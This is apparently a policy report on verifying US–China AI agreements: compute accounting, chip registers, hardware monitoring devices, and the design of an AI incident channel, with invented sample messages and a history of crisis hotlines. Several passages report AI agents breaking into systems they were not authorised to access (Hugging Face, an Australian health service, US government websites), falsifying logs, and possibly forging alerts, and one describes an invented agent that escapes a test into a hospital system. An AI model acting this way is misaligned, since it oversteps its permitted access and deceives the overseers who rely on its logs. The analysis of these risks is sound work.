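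A power meter on the site would be more precise. It could show how hard the chips were working, and inspectors could compare that with the work the owner had declared. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power use alone could reliably distinguish training from other work if a government tried to disguise the training.

The totals would also have to be very accurate. A site with 100,000 H100 chips provides 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors' totals were off by 1%, they could miss 720,000 chip-hours. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume in MIRI's draft treaty, that is enough for about 2.5 × 10^24 calculations, two and a half times the largest training run the treaty would allow. This kind of accounting suits a rule about very large projects much better than a strict ban. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to work that occupies thousands of chips for several months,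 and say it may be more practical to start at hundreds of thousands of chips.

A chip register would record who owned each AI chip and where it was, with an update at every sale. It could show that no large group of chips was missing, which satellites cannot do. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to hunting for hidden buildings, because developers are learning to train one model across many small sites, while only a few factories can make the chips. They think governments could set up a register in under a year. The hard part would be registering existing chips, because researchers have not yet traced the owners of millions already sold, and smugglers would not report theirs.

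The register would also be a list of targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, and that a country could shield its sites or deter attacks on them. This reply is less reassuring if rivals follow MAIM, because its supporters would treat heavy shielding as a sign of guilt. The two governments could reduce the danger by giving the list to a small joint office and promising not to attack anything on it.

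Inspectors on site could confirm the register by counting chips, and could leave cameras to show whether any were later removed. This requires no new technology, and Scher and Thiergart say it could be done "immediately." But a visit reveals how a company arranges and cools its machines, and perhaps what else is in the building, so the timing depends entirely on whether the host lets inspectors in.

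They also describe a restriction that inspectors could check without seeing any code. The owner would divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to everything outside. A group could still answer customers' questions, because sending text requires little capacity, but the groups could not exchange data fast enough to train a large model together efficiently. This would give strong assurance that a site meant to serve customers was not being used for such training. It would not rule out using the site to run many AI systems that do research, because they can also work by reading and writing text.

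Inspections can also cast suspicion on an innocent country. In the example, one innocent site in five fails to get a clean report, and a bad report raises the probability of a hidden programme from 42% to about 74%, far above the level at which sabotage looked worthwhile. An innocent government that understood this might refuse the inspection. Baker and colleagues propose that the inspecting country respond to an ambiguous result in stages, first asking for an explanation, then investigating one point more closely, and only later demanding a temporary halt or imposing penalties. The two governments should agree on those stages before the first visit.

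Some facts are easier to verify by asking people than by monitoring chips. Hundreds of employees would know whether a company's staff still decide when to train a new model, but no camera could record it. Baker and colleagues include confidential interviews and whistleblower programmes among their verification methods, and consider them the closest to ready. How well these work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A Chinese engineer who reported a state project to a body that included Americans would take an enormous risk, and an American with a security clearance could go to prison for a similar disclosure.

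### Checks built into hardware

The most intrusive methods would record AI chip use on the chips themselves. A chip could be designed to start only with approved basic software, which could keep a signed log of the chip's work. Baker and colleagues think this would offer the clearest possible view of how chips are used. But inspectors would have to trust logs from the other country's chips, such as Nvidia's for the Chinese and Huawei's for the Americans. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) explains that nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. New chips would also take several years to replace a useful share of the old ones.

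Harack and colleagues therefore favour separate devices attached to existing equipment. For example, a device on the network cables could record the traffic between chips. It would not need to be especially fast or advanced, so the two countries could make it together in an older factory and take samples apart. They think engineers might design, build and install such devices after as little as several months of concentrated work, although they admit that many questions about cost and large-scale use remain open.

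Each device would produce a "cryptographic commitment", a short code calculated from the data. The code works like a seal. It doesn't reveal the data, but if the owner later presented different data, the code would not match. A check would then proceed as follows:

1. The company trains a model, while the devices send commitments to the inspecting country.
2. The company takes the original data and code to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and guard together.
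3. Computers there calculate the commitments again and compare them with the originals.
4. If they match, the computers run the inspecting country's secret tests.
5. Only the results leave the building.

This method comes closer than any other to proving what a project did while keeping its techniques secret. It would reveal almost nothing if it worked. But one building would hold the most valuable secrets of both countries' AI companies, and both intelligence services would know where it was, so a failure would expose all of those secrets. The method also would not find chips that had no device attached, so the countries would still need the register and the inspectors.

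Another design, called FlexHEG, puts a secure processor beside each AI chip inside an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone opens it. The processor could check the chip's work against a declaration and enforce any rules the two countries agreed on. Because a foreign government might learn to use the device to stop chips, Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any shutdown.

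Scher and Thiergart estimate how long it would take to design and introduce these measures.

| Measure | Estimated time | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Possible at once | Permission to enter |
| Register of chip owners and locations | Under 1 year | Smuggled chips |
| Seals and sensors that reveal tampering | 1 to 5 years | Some versions need new chips |
| Confidential computing | 1 to 4 years | Unknown resistance to attack by a state |
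| FlexHEG | 2 to 5 years | A secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure |

They call these quick, low-confidence estimates, and they assume as much political will as the United States had after the attacks of 11 September 2001. For the harder items, they expect that fewer than 200 experts could solve the remaining technical problems within a year, and that thousands of people would then have to implement the solutions.

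Harack and colleagues similarly conclude that governments cannot verify rules on data centre computing today but could do so after five years of serious effort. They deliberately assume difficult conditions, in which developers can train large models across many small sites and armies and spies use the same systems. The five years begin only when governments start work. In April 2026 Harack still wrote that a robust system would take a few years, so the wait had hardly shortened since the first of these studies.

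### What each country could offer alone

Until then, either government could offer assurances without an agreement. China's most obvious offer is its open-weight models, which Americans can already test. The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* adds that Chinese researchers publish many of their methods in English, and that China declined to buy Nvidia's H20 chips even after Washington allowed the sale. A country that put the race to AGI above everything else would presumably have bought them.

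The refusal is better evidence than a speech because China gave up computing power, though Beijing may just have wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. Open weights don't show what data the developer used or what its other chips are doing, and the developer may have a better model it hasn't released. *MAD problem* reports that the documents released with DeepSeek's V4 in April 2026 left out safeguards that are common in American labs. There may also be fewer open models in future. According to Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and restricting them to approved users, partly from fear that the United States could use them to attack Chinese networks. That might make the models safer, but American analysts would lose their best source of information on Chinese AI.

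The United States offers almost the reverse. Its leading companies describe their tests and safeguards at length, sometimes for models that few people can use, but keep the weights secret. A Chinese analyst can read what a company says it looked for but can't repeat the tests on the model. Neither country's disclosures cover the models that would worry the other most, which are those whose existence is secret. Companies in both countries also have commercial reasons for what they publish, so they would probably keep publishing it even if their government had a secret programme.

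An offer is more convincing if a government acting in bad faith would lose something by making it. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* argues that American leaders will ignore Chinese speeches about safety while Chinese developers are less open than the least open American ones. They might take notice, it argues, if China passed a binding law at least as strong as SB 53, California's 2025 law on transparency at frontier AI companies. Chinese research on frontier safety is growing, with monthly papers up about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to a column in Jewish World Review. But companies don't have to act on that research, whereas they would have to obey a law, although a government could still exempt its own laboratories.

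Washington could match this by letting evaluators from a country that Beijing trusts examine unreleased models. Both governments could also keep AI data centres away from secret military equipment, as Harack and colleagues advise, so that later inspections would expose less. Separating them would cost little while a site is still being planned, but much more once a company has built a data centre next to an air base.

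The two countries could also start developing verification tools together. During the Cold War, American and Soviet experts worked jointly on satellite monitoring, inspection techniques and exchanges of missile data, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*. Engineers from both countries could build a network device and let each side's hackers attack it on a small cluster that trains nothing valuable. They wouldn't need to know the terms of a future agreement, because much of the same equipment could check many different rules.

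## Setting up the alert channel: triggers, staff and messages

The two governments could open a line for urgent messages within weeks if they agreed on how to use it, while tamper-proof devices and joint data centres are years away. In the autumn of 2026, they had agreed to have a line but had settled very little else about it.

On 17 November, two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that no public statement explained who would staff the channel, which incidents would count, or what either government should do after an alert. The contents of a message were also unspecified. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether an incident meant a stolen model, a break-in by AI or a market crash, and who would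 staff each end of the line. On the day of the meeting, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* predicted that officials would settle the details within days. Later reports did not provide them. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes only a dialogue in which the two countries can notify each other of threats.

The speed of the agreement may explain the gaps. The Americans proposed the system on 20 September. The next day, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Beijing had not said whether it accepted. Both governments had announced the channel by 26 September. Officials who wanted more detail could have drawn on outside experts' work, since *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (christian.r, 2024) had argued for such a line two years earlier.

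### Notices and inquiries

Each government could use such a channel to send the other two kinds of message: notices, such as "One of our systems has caused harm on your side", and inquiries, such as "What is this project?"

The sender of a notice has most of the facts, and the recipient may have only hours to protect a hospital or a power station. The recipient of an inquiry has the facts, but it must find the right company or ministry and then decide how much to reveal, which can reasonably take days. A duty officer can pass on a notice at any hour but can't answer an inquiry about, for example, the purpose of a building in Inner Mongolia.

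The September texts provide only for "incidents", and Bessent's version is narrower still. According to EconoTimes, he described a way for either government to tell the other about a serious incident involving its own models. A new data centre is not an incident, however suspicious it looks, so a government asked about one could fairly reply that the channel does not cover it.

One type of question, from the victim of an incident, does seem to fit. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher whom The Straits Times quotes from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, imagines AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure and finds it unclear how either government would then "assure the other a deliberate attack was not underway". The victim may well discover the agents before their owner does. If Chinese engineers found an American agent in a railway's signalling system, Beijing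 would want to ask at once whether Washington knew about it.

Questions about projects are harder to fit in, and many American officials would not want to try. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, insisting that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He could see frequent Chinese questions about American data centres as that kind of drift. Either government could also use inquiries to look for secrets, and would lose almost nothing by trying. And if routine questions filled the line, an officer might be slow to notice the message about the hospital.

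But the two governments need a channel for these questions. In the earlier example of a government choosing between waiting and sabotage, a truthful answer about the site was worth half the cost of the sabotage. The SI Dialogue is probably the best place to ask, since ChinaTechNews.com reported that Bessent wants it to prevent misunderstandings. Deputies could take written questions between sessions, and an embassy could deliver one on any working day. The presidents could raise the gravest cases themselves, but they may not always meet as often as they do now. In Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), Bessent calls their four meetings in a year "historic in their frequency", so nobody should count on four the next year.

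The incident channel could then serve as a backup for a government so worried about a project that it might act within days. Both sides would have to agree to this use in writing, because the September wording doesn't clearly allow it.

### Which incidents should trigger a message

Three specialists suggested triggers to VOA. Paul Triolo would probably start with an autonomous agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. If an incident affected nuclear command systems or anything similarly critical, she would want the message to reach both leaders quickly.

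Some events in 2026 can be used to test these proposals. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a safety exercise. OpenAI said that in June one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during internal training and evaluation. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, EconoTimes reports. Veja adds that OpenAI's agents got into several US government websites, and that other laboratories reported similar episodes.

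In another case, which involved no break-in, an American military analyst used a chatbot to prepare an assessment, which wrongly concluded that a Chinese ship was carrying nuclear materials. US aircraft were reportedly in the air to intercept the ship before anyone caught the mistake. These details come from HeadTopics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship*, a second-hand summary of what appears to be the same event that Biddle (2026) describes in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*. They need some caution, but the case is a good test even if only the outline is true.

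The table applies each trigger to these cases, and to Chan's hospital.

| Case | Triolo: unauthorised access | Chan: serious harm | Sisson: cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Yes | Probably not | Accident in research |
| Australian health statistics | Yes, if it happened in China or the US | No sign of it | Accident in research |
| Wrong report on a Chinese ship | No | Not yet | Fits neither category |
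| Hospital shut down by accident | Yes | Yes | Accident, if it began in research |

Triolo's trigger covers the most incidents, and perhaps too many. Taken literally, "either country" would require Washington to tell Beijing that an American company's agents had broken into an American website. That would make some sense in the case of Hugging Face, because Chinese developers publish their models there and might need to check them. But Washington would not want to report most domestic break-ins, and Beijing would have no use for the reports.

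Chan's trigger would avoid the clutter, but it depends on knowing how much harm an agent has done. Working that out can take days, and by then the victim may have decided for itself who attacked it and why. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* reports that some experts fear events could move much faster.

Sisson's categories are more useful for deciding who should handle a message than for deciding whether to send one. A government is unlikely to give notice of an attack it ordered. But it might warn the other government about criminals attacking from its territory, and that warning would be valuable because the victim could otherwise blame the state for the attack.

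The ship incident falls outside all three. It fits what Shoker and colleagues call inadvertent escalation, in which leaders or operators use an AI system inappropriately and make a situation worse. They distinguish this from an accident, in which the system malfunctions. An American officer could hardly have sent a notice through the new channel before the error was discovered, but a short message afterward explaining why aircraft had appeared near a Chinese ship could have eased tensions considerably. It would also have embarrassed the Pentagon. The two governments would have to decide in advance whether to report military mistakes of this kind through the AI channel or through the lines between their armed forces.

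Some invented numbers show what is at stake in the choice. Suppose that AI agents break into 1,000 systems across the Pacific in a year, and that ten of these break-ins do serious harm. Triolo's rule would produce almost three notices a day, of which 1% mattered. Chan's would produce ten a year, most of them late. Now suppose the two governments required an urgent notice only in these situations:

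- an agent, or a copy of one, may still be running in the other country's systems;
- it has reached a system that lives or essential services depend on, whether or not it has done any damage;
- the episode could look like an attack by a state, or has set military forces moving.

If 50 break-ins a year met that test, including nine of the ten harmful ones, an officer would see about one notice a week, and nearly a fifth of the notices would be about harmful break-ins. The other break-ins could go into a monthly list. Australia's case would belong on that list if the agent had stopped and somebody had accounted for every copy.

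Officials could check these rules against more cases before adopting them. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that concrete scenarios in which AI errors start or worsen a war are still lacking, and that "we should do this homework before paying a terrible price". Teams from both countries could work through a dozen such scenarios in a couple of days and mark where they would have sent a message. Their disagreements would show where the wording needed work.

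### What companies must tell their governments

Triolo puts domestic reporting rules first because a government can't warn another about an incident it doesn't know about. When an AI agent escapes from a test, the company running the test has the logs and the engineers, and it may have strong reasons to keep quiet until it has consulted its lawyers.

The United States has no general federal law that makes AI developers do this. Trump's Super Intelligence Force is only considering whether to require developers to report security breaches, and the testing scheme he ordered in June is voluntary. A 2022 federal law will require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours once its regulations take effect, but that duty falls on victims, so it would not cover an AI company whose agent broke into a Chinese hospital.

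California's SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers, comes closer. It gives them 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition covers loss of control of a model, if someone is killed or injured as a result. It also covers a model that deceives its own developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception points to a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face agents hurt nobody. They did falsify logs, but during a safety exercise, so whether the law applied could be disputed. Even if it did, a report on the fifteenth day would come too late to be useful for a hotline, and California may pass reports to Washington but doesn't have to.

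Congress could close the gap. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections and that many of them promise action on AI. It also reports that nobody yet knows what form that action will take, and that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special AI panel to protect their own jurisdiction.

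China's deadlines are much shorter. Under rules from the Cyberspace Administration that took effect in November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report a significant cyber incident, and most other network operators have four. The authorities grade incidents by measures such as money lost and the number of people whose data leaked. But the rules deal mainly with harm to an operator's own network. If a Chinese company's AI agent broke into an American bank without harming the company's own systems, the company might conclude that it had nothing to report.

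Beijing might learn within hours that an American AI agent had attacked a Chinese railway, while Washington might wait two weeks for the developer's report or never receive one.

Poor reporting also makes the notices that do arrive less convincing. Suppose Chinese officials find an American agent in a power company's network and put the chance of a deliberate attack at 30%. If it was an accident, Washington sends a notice within two hours 80% of the time. If it was an attack, Washington sends a false notice as cover 20% of the time. (The numbers are invented again.) After a notice, the probability of an attack falls to

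0.06 / (0.06 + 0.56) = about 10%.

If American companies report so slowly that Washington can give notice of only 30% of accidents in time, the result is

0.06 / (0.06 + 0.21) = about 22%.

Better reporting also makes silence more suspicious. With good reporting, Chinese officials who heard nothing for two hours would raise their estimate of the chance of an attack from 30% to about 63%, because they would expect an innocent Washington to have written by then. With poor reporting, they would raise it only to 33%. The governments should therefore not promise notices faster than their companies can supply the facts. If they promised notice within two hours but the law allowed fifteen days for reporting, ordinary bureaucratic delay would look like evidence of an attack.

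Both countries need to require a report within hours of an AI agent reaching a system its operator did not authorise it to access. The first report could be a phone call made before most of the facts are known.

### What earlier lines used, and how they fared

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after messages during the Cuban missile crisis had taken hours to arrive. The line connected teleprinters, not telephones. Its designers preferred text because a leader speaking through an interpreter can easily mishear or say something rash. Each government wrote in its own language and left translation to the recipient. They encrypted messages with commercial Norwegian machines and single-use tapes of random characters, so neither side had to show the other its own secret codes.

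The line carried its first crisis messages during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the US aircraft heading towards the area were only going to investigate. That was a notice in the sense used here, and it dealt with much the same problem as the one posed by the aircraft near the Chinese ship. A farmer in Finland once ploughed through the line's cable, and the two governments later added satellite links.

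In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on nuclear accidents, which gave their hotline a list of triggers. Each government promised to notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war. Each also promised to notify the other if its warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference. For other unexplained nuclear incidents, the agreement allowed each side to inform the other "or request information". The agreement thus covered both notices and inquiries, but only about incidents, not suspicious projects.

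It is hard to tell how well the 1971 agreement worked, because in most years there was nothing to report. In October 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev promptly told Ronald Reagan about a fire on a Soviet missile submarine near Bermuda and assured him that there was no danger of a nuclear explosion. Six months earlier, Moscow had admitted the Chernobyl disaster only after Swedish instruments detected the fallout. The agreement did not cover that accident because a reactor is not a weapon.

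The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on in 1987 and opened the following year, handled more routine business. One was in the State Department and the other in the Soviet defence ministry. Their staff worked around the clock and exchanged notices of missile launches, and later of inspections and weapons movements, in fixed formats. If field 4 always holds the launch area, for example, an officer can read most of a message before anyone translates it. Under the New START treaty alone, the United States and Russia exchanged about 25,000 notifications. Russia stopped sending those in 2023, but said it would keep giving notice of missile launches under an older agreement. In 2013 the two governments allowed the centres to carry questions about cyber incidents, and the Obama administration used them in 2016 to warn Moscow about interference in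 the presidential election.

The closest precedent, a US–China hotline for cyber disputes, fared worst. Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed on it in September 2015 as part of a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime. Officials could use the hotline to escalate a case if a request for help had gone badly. The dialogue met three times before Obama left office. The first Trump administration replaced it with another, which met once, in October 2017. Both sides promised then to keep the hotline, but there has been hardly any public record of it since.

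| Arrangement | Form | Staff and formats | Encryption | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Text by teleprinter | Round-the-clock operators; free text | One-time tapes | Used in several crises |
| Accidents agreement, 1971 | Mainly the hotline | Agreed list of triggers | The hotline's | Few known cases |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 | Text and images by satellite | Round-the-clock staff; fixed formats | Secure link | Tens of thousands of routine notices |
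| US–China cyber hotline, 2015 | Not made public | Ministries' contacts; no published format | Not made public | Faded with the dialogue that created it |

The failure of the 2015 line should worry people setting up the new incident channel, which is also tied to a dialogue and a friendly spell between presidents. Relations were already cooling by 1 December, when Beijing accused Washington of "smearing" its business environment, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. The 1987 centres outlasted the Soviet Union, probably in part because their officers had messages to handle every week, whatever the two presidents thought of each other. A monthly list of minor AI incidents would give the new channel some of the same routine.

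### Staff, form and security

The new channel should use text, both for the reasons that applied to the US–Soviet hotline in 1963 and because technical details must be conveyed exactly. An engineer can copy a network address from a written message, but an interpreter reading one aloud will eventually get a digit wrong. A voice line could be useful afterwards, once both sides have the same written message.

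Triolo told VOA that the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. Both countries could build on existing organisations. The State Department's centre already has officers on duty all night, and the Commerce Department has people who test models. China's internet regulator oversees CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team. Each desk would need an engineer on call, a translator, the night-time phone numbers of every large AI developer in its country, and someone who can wake a minister. Intelligence agencies should not run either desk, because a company would hesitate to report a failure to people who might want to exploit it.

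Triolo also thinks that whether the channel lasts will depend on how the two governments protect sensitive information. A notice about an escaped agent could reveal what an unreleased model can do, or point to a software flaw that nobody has fixed. Since 2021 Chinese rules have required technology companies to report such flaws to the government within 48 hours, and the American clearinghouse set up in June 2026 also collects them. Each country will suspect the other of saving the most useful flaws for its hackers. A notice should therefore give the victim enough information to find the intruder, such as network addresses and times, without explaining how to repeat the break-in. The two governments could also promise not to publish a notice without the sender's consent or use it as grounds for sanctions. Without a promise of this kind, companies and officials would be tempted to wait and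 hope that nobody noticed.

The line also needs protection from AI agents, since those that can falsify logs might also forge or delete an alert. The desks should keep the line off the public internet and exchange encryption keys by hand through their embassies, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1963. They could also send a test message every day to detect a broken or compromised line before anyone needs it.

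### A sample notice

This notice is invented, as are the incident and the desk that sends it.

| Field | Text |
|---|---|
| Sender | US AI incident desk, Washington. Notice 14. Urgent. |
| Time | Sent 06:40 UTC, 12 March 2027. Activity began at about 22:00 UTC on 11 March. The company discovered it at 03:15 UTC on 12 March. |
| System involved | A software agent running on an unreleased commercial AI model, in a company's internal test. No US government or military body operated it. |
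| What is known | The agent left the test and entered the appointments system of a hospital group in Chengdu. The company stopped every copy it could find by 04:05 UTC. |
| What is unknown | Whether any copy is still running. Whether the agent changed or copied patient records. Whether it reached other systems. |
| What is asked | Please check the hospital group for connections from the attached addresses, keep the logs, and tell us if activity continues. We will write again at 08:40 UTC, with or without news. |

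The sender field identifies an office that can answer follow-up questions, and the message number lets the recipient see whether an earlier message is missing. Times are in UTC because the activity began when it was 11 March in Washington and 12 March in Chengdu. Chinese investigators can use the start time to decide how far back to look. Listing the discovery time as well shows how long the Americans took to notice the activity, which the sender may be reluctant to admit.

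The system field uses "a software agent running on an unreleased commercial AI model" instead of the ambiguous term "SI incident". The longer phrase is clumsier but much harder to mistake for a description of a superintelligence. The sentence about government and military bodies addresses LaRoche's worry about a deliberate attack. An attacker could write the same sentence, so it is credible mainly because the recipient can check the rest of the message against the hospital's own logs.

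Listing the unknowns helps keep the notice credible, though officials will be tempted to leave them out because they make the sender look less in control. If the notice claimed that the agent had stopped and Chinese engineers then found it running, they would doubt the rest of it. The request is short enough to carry out in an hour or two, and giving a time for the next message means Beijing doesn't have to guess whether silence is a bad sign.

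### A sample inquiry

Here the Chinese side writes, through the deputies who run the dialogue. The site is also invented.

| Field | Text |
|---|---|
| Sender | Office of the Chinese deputy for the AI dialogue, Beijing. Inquiry 3. Not an alert. |
| Time | Sent 02:00 UTC, 5 April 2027. Based on commercial satellite photographs from January to March and on public records. |
| System involved | A data centre in northern Nevada, at the attached coordinates. We do not know which AI systems, if any, it runs. |
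| What is known | The site appears to hold more than 100,000 H100-equivalents and stands on federal land. At least nine researchers from one AI company have published nothing since it opened. |
| What is unknown | Who uses the site, and for what. Whether the researchers' silence has anything to do with it. |
| What is asked | Who are the owner and the main user? Can AI systems there begin training a new general model without a person's approval? Please reply by 19 April. We will answer the same questions about one Chinese site of your choice. |

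The label "Not an alert" keeps the message away from the night desk. The dates of the photographs matter because a site can change hands in three months, and Washington may reply that the evidence is old. By citing only commercial pictures and public records, Beijing avoids revealing what its spies can see. Sometimes that material will not be enough to support a question, and Beijing will have to either drop the question or risk exposing a secret source.

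The known facts are two signs with no obvious common cause, which meets the condition for an inquiry in the draft list of measures. Listing them without the words "strategic project" lets an American official correct a fact without having to reject an accusation. The unknowns matter more here than in the notice because they show the recipient which answer would help. If Washington replied that the site studies the weather but said nothing about the researchers, it would address only half of the worry.

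Both questions come from the same list, so the American deputy would already have agreed that they are reasonable to ask. Two weeks leaves time to consult the company. The offer to answer in return gives Washington a reason to reply and makes it harder to dismiss the inquiry as espionage.

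## Using the channel in a crisis and getting an answer

American officials have often struggled to get a reply from Beijing in a crisis. After American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, Jiang Zemin refused to take Bill Clinton's call for several days, according to *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026). The two governments had announced a secure telephone link between the presidents only a year earlier.

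### The record since 2001

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed at a military base on Hainan island. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, tried to reach the foreign ministry as soon as he heard. Darryl Johnson, who handled the crisis at the State Department, says in ADST's *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016) that the ministry received Prueher at 7 pm, almost 12 hours after the collision. In The Wire China's *Eleven Days, Part I* (2026), Prueher says the ministry called him at about 9 pm. *Remembering the 2001 Airplane Incident Between China and the United States* (2009), by Tang, then China's foreign minister, puts the collision at 9:07 am, so Prueher's time fits the 12 hours better.

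Al Bawaba's *China Silent as US Sends Diplomats to Stricken Navy Plane* (2001) quotes an embassy spokesman who said that day that Americans had been in contact with Chinese officials throughout. But nobody with authority would discuss what had happened. Johnson believed Beijing had no equivalent of the State Department's all-night operations centre, and he later heard that most leaders had been out of town planting trees for Arbor Day. Prueher thought Chinese officials wanted a plan before they talked to anyone.

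Even then, the foreign ministry could not speak for the armed forces. It promised access to the crew on the second day, but officers on Hainan kept American diplomats waiting until late on the third. On 4 April Jiang left for Latin America. Johnson says the talks almost stopped because the leadership had delegated no authority, whereas Tang says Jiang put Hu Jintao in charge before leaving. Hu may have been in charge but not free to agree a settlement, since the two governments agreed on the text of a letter within about two days of Jiang's return. China released the crew after 11 days.

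The two defence ministries agreed to set up their own telephone link in February 2008, after years of talks, as Patterson reported in *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries*. It worked well that spring, when an American admiral used it to offer help after the Sichuan earthquake, according to DVIDS's *Mullen Cites Value of Hotline, Military Contacts With China*. But in October China suspended military dialogue over arms sales to Taiwan, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (2009) records. In March 2009, Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship.

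Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023) quotes Kristen Gunness, who was advising the head of the US Navy at the time of the call: "No one answered. It just rang." It took about 24 hours for officials to talk. David Sedney, who negotiated the link for the Pentagon, recalled that Chinese staff answered test calls and thanked the Americans for holiday greetings. If the subject was sensitive, he said, they promised to check with their leaders, and nothing happened.

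The link is a procedure for requesting a call, and the 2008 agreement gave the other side at least 48 hours to respond. Under a later annex, published by the USC U.S.-China Institute, either military can request a call without notice in a crisis. The other should reply in writing within 24 hours, even if it refuses, and either can propose a substitute if the right official is unavailable. The procedures in both documents are voluntary.

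When Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, could not reach their Chinese counterparts. The direct lines still existed (South China Morning Post, *What defence dialogues did Beijing cancel after Pelosi’s Taiwan trip*). On 5 August, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs cancelled talks between regional commanders and on defence policy, as well as meetings on maritime safety (*The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures*, 2022). A defence ministry spokesman called the measures a "necessary warning" and accused the Americans of creating crises in the name of managing them (Jiang Chenglong, *China's Defense Ministry defends cancellation of military talks*, 2022).

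Austin did speak to his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, that November (Stars and Stripes, 2023). But the two countries' top military officers went about 17 months without talking, until December 2023, according to Joseph Clark's *Brown Speaks With Chinese Counterpart*.

On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Beijing said it was a civilian airship that had drifted off course, New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) reported. Within hours of the shootdown, Austin asked for a call, and Wei declined. China's defence ministry waited nearly a week to explain the refusal publicly, saying the United States had "failed to create a proper atmosphere" for talks, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s defense minister snubs US counterpart over balloon shooting*. The two countries' defence chiefs did not have another substantive conversation until April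 2024. Washington had also cut off a contact by cancelling Secretary of State Antony Blinken's visit to Beijing.

One difficult call did succeed in the autumn of 2020, when Milley used the defence link to assure his Chinese counterpart that Trump would not start a crisis with China before the American election. Freeman and McFarland think Beijing welcomed the call because it feared an imminent American attack, a fear the Pentagon had heard about from people in unofficial talks. If they are right, China will probably read a notice that an American AI agent is loose in one of its hospitals, but it has much less to gain from answering an American inquiry about a Chinese data centre.

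### What the two militaries agreed in 2026

In September 2026, Beijing announced a memorandum on military crisis communication that could improve this record. But Beijing did not say in the announcement whether the memorandum would create a new hotline, set procedures for existing ones or define which events call for a consultation, according to United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper relaying a Hong Kong report.

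US and Chinese defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November for what Beijing counts as the fourth meeting of their crisis communication working group. According to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, the Pentagon said they discussed additional channels and faster ways to exchange information, but it reported no specific agreements. This time Washington seems to have delayed the memorandum. Kommersant's *SCMP*, a Russian summary of a Hong Kong report, says Beijing was keen to finish it, but the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed about its scope.

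Neither government had announced a signature by 21 November. The maritime safety meetings that China cancelled in 2022 had resumed, but either government could cancel them again. One meeting took place in Shanghai during the week of the Shenzhen summit, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

### Why nobody answers

Freeman and McFarland explain that junior Chinese officials who deal directly with a foreign government risk accusations of foreign influence. They therefore wait until the leadership has consulted everyone concerned and chosen a response, which can take days. Chinese leaders also doubt that hotlines make a crisis safer. They see hotlines as "seatbelts for speeders" that would encourage the United States to keep sending ships and aircraft close to China. Some Chinese strategists treat a crisis as a chance to show resolve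 and gain leverage, and a quick conversation could waste that chance.

| Cause of silence | Example | What an AI channel could settle in advance |
|---|---|---|
| The person on duty has no authority | Staff who promised to check with their leaders | Written permission to acknowledge a message, ask factual questions and give a time for the next reply |
| The leadership has not decided | The first day of the 2001 crisis | A named deputy and substitute who can send facts before leaders agree on a position |
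| Refusal is a signal | August 2022 and February 2023 | Very little |

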